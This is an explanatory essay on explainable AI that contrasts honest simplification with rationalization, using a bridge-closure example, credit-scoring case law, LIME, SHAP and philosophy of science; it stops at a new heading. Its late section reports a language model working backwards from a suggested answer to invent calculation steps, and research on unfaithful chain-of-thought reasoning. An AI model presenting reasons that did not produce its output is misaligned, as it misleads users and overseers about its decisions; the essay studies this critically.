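# Honest Simplification and Rationalization in AI Explanations

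## The problem and a worked example

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to tell people why a computer system produced a particular output, such as refusing a loan, flagging a scan or closing a road. It exists because many current systems base their decisions on more factors than a person can follow. Engineers build these systems by machine learning, adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. The finished system may weigh thousands of features of a case at once, but people who ask why it reached an output still want an answer of a few sentences. Such an answer is a *summary*, the system's account of its reasons in a form short enough for a person to follow.

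Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone does not make a summary dishonest. An *honest simplification* omits or distorts only what did not decide the output, and does not hide that it does so. A *rationalization* presents reasons that did not produce the output as if they had. Both can be short, fluent and convincing, and a reader who has only the text may be unable to tell them apart.

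*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, found that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. It also found that they explain events by picking one or two causes from a very long list. Miller notes that the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. The child can test that explanation by bouncing the ball again, but a person who gets two reasons from an AI system usually cannot see the list they were picked from.

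The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer in Austria who was in this position. A mobile telephone operator refused her a contract of 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her the score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at the score. A Vienna court later appointed an expert, who wanted the firm to provide her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, the intervals within which different data receive the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's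 account.

According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. It may help to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual*, a version of the case with something changed to show whether the output changes too. The court wanted an account that a customer can follow and that is also true of the procedure, and it is not obvious that one text can always be both.

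### Two questions in one word

Part of the trouble is that "why" can ask for two different things, which the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants to know what brings it about. Someone who is told that a man must have died of a heart attack, and asks why, wants grounds for believing it. Hempel called the first kind of question explanation-seeking and the second reason-seeking, or epistemic.

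He also saw a connection between them, since a good explanation of why something happened always gives possible grounds for believing that it happened. With machines, this connection is easy to misuse. An account of how a system came to close a bridge gives excellent grounds for believing that the system closed it, but not, by itself, for believing that the bridge is unsafe.

When a person asks why about a system's output, they may want a *justification*, the reasons the output is right, or an *explanation*, the reasons the system gave it. Miller makes the same distinction and adds that a justification need not describe how the decision came about. The two often coincide, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because it works.

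A good reason for an action can differ from the reason someone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but the Chancellor is corrupt and acts because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she talks about obesity in parliament, everything she says about the tax may be true, but her speech is false as an answer to why she introduced it. Philosophers call the reason that favours the tax a normative reason and the reason that moved her a motivating reason. The same distinction applies to a machine, even one without motives, as long as some features of a case produced its output and others did not.

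AI developers encountered the same split early on. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a model that answers questions about a picture and then writes a justification for its answer. The model also produces two maps of the picture, one showing the regions it gave weight to when answering and the other showing those it gave weight to when writing the justification. If the maps differ, the justification drew on different parts of the picture than the answer did.

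People disagree about whether they should want explanations at all from large language models, which write fluent justifications. These programs produce text one fragment at a time by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) makes the sceptical case. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model produces more text in the same way it produced the output. A true account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, the model's internal numbers or the activity inside it, and the new text need not mention any of these.

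*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It agrees that a model asked why it gave an answer produces an account of the subject matter and does not trace its own workings. But it argues that people want exactly this kind of explanation, one whose reasons, if true, make sense of the answer. It adds that people explaining their own choices do not have access to the mechanism of their brains either.

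The comparison with brains is fair up to a point. Nobody asks the Chancellor for a record of her neurons, but people do want the reasons she acted on, not just reasons that make sense of the tax, which the obesity speech already gives. An AI's explanation can likewise use ordinary terms ("the cracks are growing") and still be true of what produced the output. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* leaves out this possibility and argues as if the only choices were a trace of the mechanism and a good story about the domain. Whether a given system can explain itself this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

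Which request matters depends on what the person is going to do. An engineer deciding whether to keep a bridge shut can check a justification by looking at the cracks, and then ignore where the advice came from. A regulator who suspects that a lender is using a forbidden ground can't confirm it from a justification, however good.

### Faithful and plausible

A summary is *faithful* if it is true to the process that produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The usual reference for these terms is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on systems that process language. It credits the distinction to earlier work, including *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017). Its own contribution was to insist that researchers stop measuring one property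 and reporting the other.

Their worst case involves a judge who receives a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the system's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may base a legal decision on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction, and she won't be able to tell from the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show that a bad explanation can still be useful. In their example, a tool highlights the words in a text on which a system supposedly relied. When the system is right, the tool highlights random content words. When the system is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and they make better decisions as a result. But the highlights are still random, and the better decisions show only that the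 look of the highlights correlates with the system's accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because a reader who could see whether an account matched the system's process would already understand the system and would not need the account. Readers can report whether an account convinces them, but that is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong. They add that conviction varies with the reader. A layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms in which a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. A model can also give a wrong answer with an accurate account of how it got there.

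Herman's paper shows why the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is not quite the same as the distinction between honest simplification and rationalization. Herman divided explanations into descriptive ones, which match the underlying system as closely as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. One of Herman's examples is a decision tree, a flow chart of questions, that is forty levels deep. A person can follow it if it is cut to ten levels, but in Herman's terms the cut is a persuasive step. By that standard, every short account of a large system is to some degree persuasive, including the honest ones. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation only approximates the process and must lose information, so they want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. But readers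 can't tell from a grade alone whether the missing information mattered.

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer and improves answers on hard problems. It often reads like a derivation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is working on a problem written on a whiteboard and loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, which is there to help them continue after the next memory loss. They may do several calculations in their head and write down one result, or use a private shorthand, so a visitor who reads the board as prose may misunderstand it.

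A model uses its chain of thought in producing its output, so the chain of thought is part of the process in a way that a later answer to "why?" is not. It can still describe that process poorly. The whiteboard story shows how such text could mislead, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

### The bridge

An invented case makes the problem small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a system watches over a road bridge. It gives points for each ground of concern, adds them up, and closes the bridge when the score exceeds 50. One morning the points are these:

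| Ground | Points |
|---|---|
| Crack growth | 30 |
| Shift in vibration | 18 |
| A hundred small sensor readings (each between −1 and +1), together | 6 |
| Age of the bridge | 0 |
| **Score** | **54** |

The score is above 50, and the system closes the bridge. The bridge is old, and the system has its age on file but gives no points for age.

A resident who now has to drive the long way round asks why. Here are three summaries the system might give:

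- **Summary A:** "Crack growth and vibration, with many small readings that tipped the balance; without any one of the three it would have stayed open."
- **Summary B:** "Crack growth and vibration."
- **Summary C:** "The bridge is old, and old bridges fail."

Few real systems simply add up separate factors, and the effect of one factor often depends on the others. Nobody has a table of the whole process for a large language model. This example is useful because it does have one, so anyone can check a summary against it.

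Summary B is probably what a busy engineer would write. It leaves out 100 of the system's 103 inputs, though those account for only 6 of the 54 points, and it gives no hint that anything is missing. Summary A is longer and less tidy, and a suspicious resident might find "many small readings" evasive because it names no particular reading. But it is the only one of the three that includes a claim about what would have happened if things had been different.

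Most residents would probably accept summary C without asking anything more, and both halves of it may well be true. An inspector who thought the bridge should already have been closed could offer the same words in good faith as a justification, and a resident who believed them would stay off a bridge with growing cracks.

Which of the three, then, are honest simplifications, and how could the resident find out without the table?

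## What a short explanation may leave out or distort

Some critics would reject all three summaries of the bridge closure, including the most careful one. Their argument has three steps:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the system must differ from it somewhere.
2. An explanation that differs from the system is wrong.
3. A wrong explanation misleads the people who rely on it.

If every step of the argument holds, no explanation short enough for a person to follow can be an honest simplification, and the sensible course is to stop using systems that need such explanations.

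In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) criticizes a common way of explaining *black boxes*, systems that are too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owners keep them secret. An engineer builds a second, simpler model, called a *surrogate*, that reproduces most of the black box's outputs, and offers it as the explanation.

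"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. A surrogate that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so if people still need the black box, its surrogate must be wrong in some cases. She adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box only 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

The 90 percent argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run both models on a case can check whether they agree. If the black box refused a loan that the surrogate would have granted, the engineer can see that the surrogate can't explain the refusal and discard that explanation. The customer usually can't run either model, so she depends on the engineer to check.

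A surrogate that gives the same output for a different reason is much harder to spot. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a weighted sum that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be a weighted sum, and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then predict COMPAS's output fairly well even if COMPAS did not use race. She would prefer people to call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Similarly, in a town where only old bridges have growing cracks, the rule "it closes old bridges" would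 predict every closure, although age adds no points.

Rudin also objects to explanations that are correct but leave out too much. A *saliency map* shades the parts of a picture that mattered most to a system's answer. She shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered, but not how the system used them.

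She proposes using models that people can read directly. She points to a list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that performance on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 percent between methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule: for decisions that deeply affect lives, nobody should deploy a black box without proving that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Under this rule, black boxes would rarely, if ever, make such decisions.

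For loans and bail, where the data come as a table of meaningful columns, there is a strong case for using a simple model instead of explaining a complicated one that works no better. But nobody has written a large language model as a short list of rules, and people already use these models for advice that matters. Whether they can get an honest short account from a system with no readable replacement depends on the three steps.

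### How much a simple account must get wrong

Rao (2025) turned the first step into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The theorem relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, a measure of how much it takes to describe something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a system, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a given programming language that produces the same output as the system on every possible input. Using a different language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate K(f), but it is still useful in proofs.

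Rao defines an explanation as a function *g* that takes the same inputs as the system *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. His complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, then *f* and *g* give different outputs on at least one input.

Suppose *g* is simpler than *f* but agrees with it on every input. Then *f* and *g* are the same function, so the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*. K(f), the length of the shortest program for *f*, is therefore at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler, so the two must disagree on some input.

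The proof is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K(f), which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Any shorter program that did everything the system does would already have counted as the system's shortest program.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) depends on the system's behaviour, not its size. A network with a billion parameters could learn only to check whether a score is above 50. Its K(f) would be tiny, and a one-line explanation would match its behaviour perfectly. The theorem applies only when the behaviour itself is hard to compress.

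It also guarantees only one disagreement. Rao makes a stronger claim about systems whose outputs are random, like a long table of yeses and noes filled in by coin flips: any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong. An explanation could copy the first 60 percent of the table and answer "yes" to everything else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40 percent, or 20 percent of all inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table, so a system that behaved like coin flips would have no good short explanation. But engineers train systems on data because they expect the data to contain patterns, and a system that has learned a pattern doesn't behave like a random table.

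The most important question is which inputs to measure an explanation's error on, because users encounter only some of the inputs a system could receive. A simpler explanation can have zero average error on the inputs they encounter. Rao claims in a lemma that this is impossible, but a small example disproves the lemma.

Suppose a system takes twenty yes-or-no readings. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, only a hundred ever occur. On those hundred, the system follows the parity rule, answering "yes" when the number of positive readings is odd. On all the others, it follows a table of coin flips. Any program for the whole system must contain that table, so the length of the shortest one, K(f), is about a million bits. The parity rule takes one line of code and matches the system on every input that occurs.

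Rao's proof goes wrong because he does not count the length of the corrections to the simple rule. He reasons that a short program for the inputs that occur, together with corrections for the rest, would describe the system in fewer bits than K(f), which is impossible. But here the corrections are the million-bit table.

The parity rule is also no better than a guess for new combinations of readings, and a reader would have no way to tell from the rule itself. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes that a surrogate must reproduce every output observed so far, a stricter standard than usual because engineers normally tolerate some error. The standard does not guarantee that the surrogate will be right about unseen cases or reveal the rules inside the black box. A surrogate could therefore meet it without explaining why a bridge closed, since that question is about those rules.

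The theorem's limits are easier to avoid when explaining a single case. Herman's decision tree with forty levels of questions can have more than a trillion endings, too many for anyone to read. But a single case passes through at most forty questions, and listing those questions and their answers explains completely and exactly how the tree reached that output. The list is long for a summary, but a person can read it in a few minutes.

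Rao agrees that explanations of a small neighbourhood of cases can be much simpler than explanations of everything, and offers a theorem to support this. It covers systems whose output changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of change in the input. If a score can move by at most 2 points per unit and an error of 1 point is acceptable, then the score of any case can serve as the whole explanation for cases within half a unit of it. This part of the proof is correct, but "cases like yours score about 54" gives no reasons. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small regions and has a program return the right number for each, but he does not count the bits needed to store those numbers. The theorem therefore holds mainly for small neighbourhoods, where it is least useful, and the tree is a better example of how local explanations can be simpler.

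All of this concerns explanations meant to stand in for a system, taking sensor readings and returning a decision on every bridge. "Crack growth and vibration" is a claim about one closure, and whether it is true depends on what happened in that closure. Rao's theorem doesn't show that such claims must be false.

### Useful falsehoods

Even so, many short accounts contain falsehoods, which disqualifies them according to the argument's last two steps. Philosophers of science have many counterexamples. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, starts with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, yet physicists use it to explain how gases behave. A deliberate distortion of this kind in a theory or model is called an *idealization*. Another of her examples is the map of the London Underground, which leaves out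 detail and also draws winding, tangled tunnels as neat lines. Passengers find their way with it despite the distortion.

Her third case, a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, went badly. The Dutch health institute RIVM built it in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Its makers later removed this distortion because it put too much of the blame on farms and too little on highways. The gas law and the nitrogen model are both false, so falsity alone can't explain why only the nitrogen model went badly.

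The philosopher of science Michael Strevens has an influential account of what makes an idealization good. It keeps an event's *difference-makers*, the factors without which the event would not have happened, and distorts only factors that made no difference. An explainer can also signal that a factor is irrelevant by setting it to an obviously false value, such as zero. The nitrogen model fails Strevens's test because the distance road pollution travels makes a difference to how much of it lands on a nature reserve.

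The gas law passes, and the mathematics shows why. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through the derivation. Physicists start from a quantity called the partition function, Z, a sum over all the states that the gas could be in. If the N particles don't interact, each has room to move in proportion to the volume V, so Z depends on volume as Vᴺ:

Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ

Here f(T) is some function of the temperature T. The pressure P is kT, where k is a constant of nature, times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V, which rearranges to the ideal gas law, PV = NkT.

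Without the false assumption, the derivation leads to a longer formula called the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of particles, C for interactions between triplets, and so on. Physicists can add terms until the formula is as accurate as they like. When the gas is thin, V is large and the extra terms are nearly zero, which leaves the ideal gas law, PV/NkT = 1. Suppose that B is −120 and V is 24,000 in the same units. The pair term lowers the result by half a percent. If someone compresses the gas until V is 600, the same term lowers it by 20 percent, and the ideal gas law is no longer a good approximation.

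Philosophers disagree about how much a simplification's falsehoods contribute to understanding. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a representation is acceptable because of the job it does in a larger body of thought, so a false one may be good enough. Sullivan and Khalifa think the false part of an idealization only makes calculations easier and important things more noticeable. Everything we can learn from the ideal gas law is also available from the longer formula, with more work. They point out that if the interactions between molecules had not dropped out of the longer formula, the ideal gas law would have wrongly implied that these interactions were irrelevant.

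For AI, this last point matters more than who is right about credit. Physicists know that the ideal gas law leaves out only what doesn't matter because they can compare it with the virial expansion, and they know when the law stops working. A person reading a summary of a large AI system has no comparable way to check it. The summary may distort only irrelevant things, but the reader can't tell whether it does.

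### LIME, SHAP and the rationalization objection

This debate centres on two methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both are meant to show how much each feature of a case contributed to a system's output.

LIME explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, such as the same loan application with a different salary or less debt, and runs the system on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, often shown as a bar chart. For a picture, LIME greys out some regions in each copy and then shows only the regions that mattered.

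LIME's developers used it to explain a system that told wolves from huskies. In the system's training photographs, the wolves stood in snow. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, which showed that the system would fail on a wolf in a green field.

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory for deciding how a team should divide its winnings. It treats the features as players and the output as the prize. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change in output that came from adding it.

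SHAP divides credit fairly among inputs, but the resulting numbers don't show whether changing one input would change the decision. Suppose one lender refuses only applicants who have both high debt and low income, while another refuses anyone who has either. Both refuse a woman who has both. Compared with an ordinary applicant whom both would accept, SHAP gives her debt and income half the credit each, for both lenders. Yet if she paid off her debt, the first lender would accept her and the second would still refuse.

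Critics call explanations like LIME's rationalizations. The philosopher Will Fleisher, who answered this criticism in 2022, calls it the *rationalization objection*. His strongest version of the objection is that LIME's weighted sum works differently from the system it explains and sometimes gives a different output, so it probably doesn't help anyone understand the system to a significant degree. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law also works differently from real gases, and its numbers are slightly off, yet students who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

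He then argues that LIME resembles a good idealized model in that it is simple enough to grasp, marks some features as unimportant by greying them out or giving them no weight, and brings out one of the many patterns in a complicated system.

Fleisher's example of a simplification that brings out a pattern comes from biology. Vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, and finite population size and sexual reproduction do affect real bats, but biologists leave them out because they would hide the pattern of repaid favours that the model describes. Similarly, LIME might show a rejected loan applicant that a slightly higher income would have got her the loan, but leave out that clearing all her old debts would have too. Fleisher thinks this is reasonable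 because small changes are more useful to her.

The bat example shows that his defence permits more than honest simplification does. Biologists know that the bat model leaves out things that matter, because its makers state their assumptions. But an applicant who sees a bar chart that omits her old debts has no reason to suspect that they mattered, and will probably conclude that they didn't. An explanation that leaves out factors that made a difference can help her only if she knows that it does so.

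Fleisher claims that nothing in principle stops methods like LIME and SHAP from giving people real understanding. That is enough to answer the third step of the critics' argument, if the step is meant as a rule about every false explanation. He doesn't claim that these methods work well today. He notes that different methods often disagree about the same output, that attackers can fool some of them, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He also says that simplicity alone shows little, since it is easy to invent a model that is simple and false.

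### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan accepts that falsity alone doesn't condemn an explanation, but wants to know which explanations are good idealizations and which are deceptive. Her paper's title stands for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations". The framework has four phases, and an explanation has to hold up in each of them:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for in this setting, such as understanding the decision or learning how to change it.
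- **Idealization practice:** the kind of simplifying that it does, and why that kind suits the purpose.
- **Ideals and rules:** the values behind the practice, and a test that can show whether the explanation lives up to them.
- **User-facing explanation:** what the person finally sees, and whether they understand its limits.

The purpose of an explanation determines which distortions are harmless. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused her, or she may want *recourse*, meaning advice on what she could change to get a yes. Suppose her gender made the biggest difference to the decision. Good recourse advice would leave it out, because she can't be expected to change it, and might tell her to pay down her debt instead. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the applicant knows that she is getting advice and not the reasons for the refusal. If the lender presented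 the same advice as the reasons, it would be hiding discrimination. The kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested can serve either purpose, so a firm that gives one should tell the customer which purpose it serves.

An explanation of a loan refusal can be true of the lender's system and still be bad advice. An applicant who learns that a higher salary would have got her the loan may change jobs to earn one. If the lender also counts time in the current job, the move could weaken her next application. To be useful to her, the explanation also has to reflect how salary and time in a job affect each other.

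Scientists face the same gap between the system and the world when they use AI to study nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) borrow Elgin's idea and speak of explanations that are "faithful enough". They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate system would not show how the phenomenon works. Accuracy measures how well the system's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the system. Neither measures whether the system reaches its predictions by the process that produces those outcomes in nature. A scientist who finds that a system relies on some feature therefore has a hypothesis to test. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is harsher about people who skip the test, and calls presenting such patterns as explanations of the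 world "neither professional nor scientific".

For the practice, Sullivan tries out Strevens's view, that a good idealization keeps the difference-makers and distorts only the rest. She does not insist that this is the right practice for AI, but methods like LIME seem to aim at it. She then offers three possible rules for testing whether they succeed:

| Rule | What an explanation must do to pass | Weakness |
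|---|---|---|
| **Map** | Give the same output as the system on every input | Ignores whether the reasons are the same |
| **Elimination** | Treat as irrelevant only features whose removal, singly or together, leaves the output unchanged | Needs a fresh test for each decision |
| **Prob** | Pass one of the other rules with a probability above some threshold | May give the likeliest reason instead of the actual one |

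The map rule requires the perfect agreement that Rudin and Rao say a simpler explanation can't have. They are right about systems whose behaviour resists compression, unless the rule covers only the inputs that occur. Even a surrogate that matches every output can rely on different features from the system it explains, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as surrogates that answer a chosen set of questions about a system. It shows more generally that when the questions don't single out one best surrogate, several incompatible ones can answer them equally well. For example, in the town where only old bridges crack, a rule about cracks and a rule about age would both pass.

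The elimination rule concerns the reasons an explanation gives. If b(X) is the system's output on a case with features X, then removing any set of features Y that the explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the output, so b(X − Y) = b(X). In the bridge example, this would mean removing everything a summary doesn't mention and checking whether the bridge still closes. The rule is too lenient in one respect, because it tests only the features an explanation sets aside, so an explanation that lists every feature passes automatically. Strevens's own test does not have this problem, because it requires the smallest set of factors that still brings about the result.

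Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fall short, though the evidence is stronger for some rules than for others. For the map rule, she cites a 2019 comparison in which the best surrogate method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. They do better under the prob version of the map rule, but she doubts that even 80 percent would be enough to claim that an explanation identifies the cause of an output.

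Sullivan knows of no direct experiment on the elimination rule, and her evidence is indirect. One group of researchers built systems for which LIME and SHAP hid the most important feature, and a dishonest firm could do the same. Another group found that tiny changes to an input could greatly change the explanation. These results show that the methods can leave out a decisive feature, but not how often they do so with systems that nobody has rigged. Sullivan is suitably careful in writing that the methods "may likely distort more than just the non-difference-makers".

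Fleisher and Sullivan both think that a false explanation can be a good one, and both compare LIME with the ideal gas law, but they disagree about what shows that an explanation is good. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only what LIME aims to do. An explanation that greys out part of a picture marks that part as irrelevant, but the part may matter, just as the interactions between molecules that the ideal gas law ignores might have mattered. Fleisher takes a method's resemblance to good science as some evidence that it gives understanding, as long as it also fits the data and predicts well. Sullivan wants a test for each kind of explanation, and for some purposes, for each decision explained.

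Sullivan has the stronger argument, for a reason that her work with Khalifa on gases shows. The ideal gas law is justified because a fuller theory agrees with it under known conditions. A method that only resembles an idealization doesn't yet have that justification. But the check Sullivan demands is hard to carry out without access to the model. An engineer can remove features from a credit model and rerun it thousands of times in an afternoon, while a customer who has only a letter can't run it once.

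One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several explanation methods together. Chemists work with two incompatible models of how atoms bond and learn something different from each. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might similarly each catch what the others miss. An attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although an attack on SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several at once can overwhelm a reader, so Sullivan thinks the approach may suit only engineers who are checking a system.

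The last phase concerns the reader, and this is where AI explanations compare least well with physics. The ideal gas law works largely because its users know roughly where it is inaccurate. An explanation of an AI system may go to a loan applicant, a nurse or a resident affected by a bridge closure, and many of them know nothing about how such systems work. So an explanation can pass every mathematical test and still fail if its readers think it is complete.

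The Underground map can mislead people in the same way. Passengers who know that it isn't drawn to scale use it to work out where to change trains, and walk when that is shorter. Visitors who don't know this may take a train from Leicester Square to Covent Garden, which are less than 300 metres apart. A short note about distances in the corner of the map would help these visitors more than a more accurate drawing of the tunnels.

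## What makes an explanation a rationalization

An explanation is a rationalization when the reasons it gives did not produce the output, even if those reasons are true or good. Summary C from the bridge example, "The bridge is old, and old bridges fail," is a rationalization because it offers age as the reason for the score, though age added no points. A note like the one in the corner of the Underground map would not fix this summary. The note works for the map because the map only leaves things out and tidies them up.

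An honest mistake differs from a rationalization. Suppose a faulty gauge reports growing cracks in a sound bridge, and the system closes the bridge and gives the summary "the cracks are growing". The summary is wrong about the bridge, but it gives the system's actual reason for closing it. An engineer who hears it will look for the cracks, find none and replace the gauge. An engineer who hears summary C will confirm that the bridge is old but learn nothing about the decision.

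| What the operator says | Kind of account | True of the bridge? | Closed the bridge? | Offered as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cracks are growing" (the gauge is faulty) | Honest mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge is old, and old bridges fail" | Rationalization | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I can't say why the system closed it, but it is old, and old bridges fail" | Open justification | Yes | No | No |

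The operator in the last row gives the same reasons as summary C but makes no claim about the decision. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* recommends a similar approach for chatbots. When asked to explain an answer, a chatbot would first say that it can't explain its own behaviour. It would then give arguments for and against the answer, labelled to say that they don't explain how the chatbot produced it.

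Whether someone is lying or confabulating depends on what they know. An operator who has read the table of points and still blames age is lying, and the explanation the resident receives is a rationalization. *Confabulation*, a term from medicine, means inventing something without realizing it. A patient with severe memory loss may describe a morning that never happened and believe it. People can confabulate about anything, but the result is a rationalization only when it concerns the reasons for something.

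The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described a patient who rationalized his own choice. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the patient's brain. Gazzaniga's team showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snowy scene to the other half, then asked him to point to matching pictures. One hand pointed to a chicken and the other to a shovel. When asked about the shovel, the patient said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. The half that controls speech had not seen the snow, and it produced a sensible reason from the chicken claw.

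### Two meanings of the word

The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones brought the word "rationalization" into psychology in *Rationalisation in Every-Day Life* (1908). He used it for the reasonable-sounding accounts people give of their actions when they do not recognize their real motives. The philosopher Donald Davidson used it in nearly the opposite sense in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), for an explanation that gives the reason for which a person acted. If someone flips a switch because she wants light, "she wanted light" is a true explanation that rationalizes her action. Many philosophers still follow Davidson, so a paper that calls an explanation "rationalizing" may not be criticizing it.

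Jones's meaning of "rationalization" depends on a point Davidson also made, that a person may have several reasons for doing something, but the one she acted on is the one that caused her to do it. Suppose a woman who takes the stairs wants exercise and also wants to avoid a colleague who uses the lift. If only the wish to avoid the colleague caused her to take the stairs, then exercise was not her reason, just as child obesity was not the Chancellor's.

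### Two definitions that fail

An explanation can be true even if someone came up with it afterwards, though people often call it a rationalization for that reason. The expert whom the Vienna court appointed in the credit case started work years after the refusal, but with the formula and the customer's data he could still have worked out exactly what produced her score.

Researchers who study language models use *post-hoc reasoning* to mean text that a model produces after its conclusion is settled. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If the remaining sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it already. The paper warns that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench*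 (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning more narrowly, as steps constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer "rather than reflecting the model's actual causal decision process". Text written after the conclusion is settled is a rationalization when it doesn't reflect that process.

There is also some evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. A common sign of post-hoc reasoning is that a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found this mostly on questions where the model already strongly preferred one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its preference was weak.

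Reasons given before an answer can also be rationalizations. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested number. A reader would still see a calculation followed by its result.

The ideal gas law contains falsehoods and is an excellent explanation, while Summary C may contain none and still misleads anyone who wants to know why the bridge closed. A rationalization therefore can't be defined as an explanation that contains falsehoods. Statements like Summary C are hard to catch by checking facts, and few tests try to catch them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for misleading output from language models. All 50 test for made-up content, but only nine test whether a model leaves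 out something relevant, and three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading.

### What people say about their own choices

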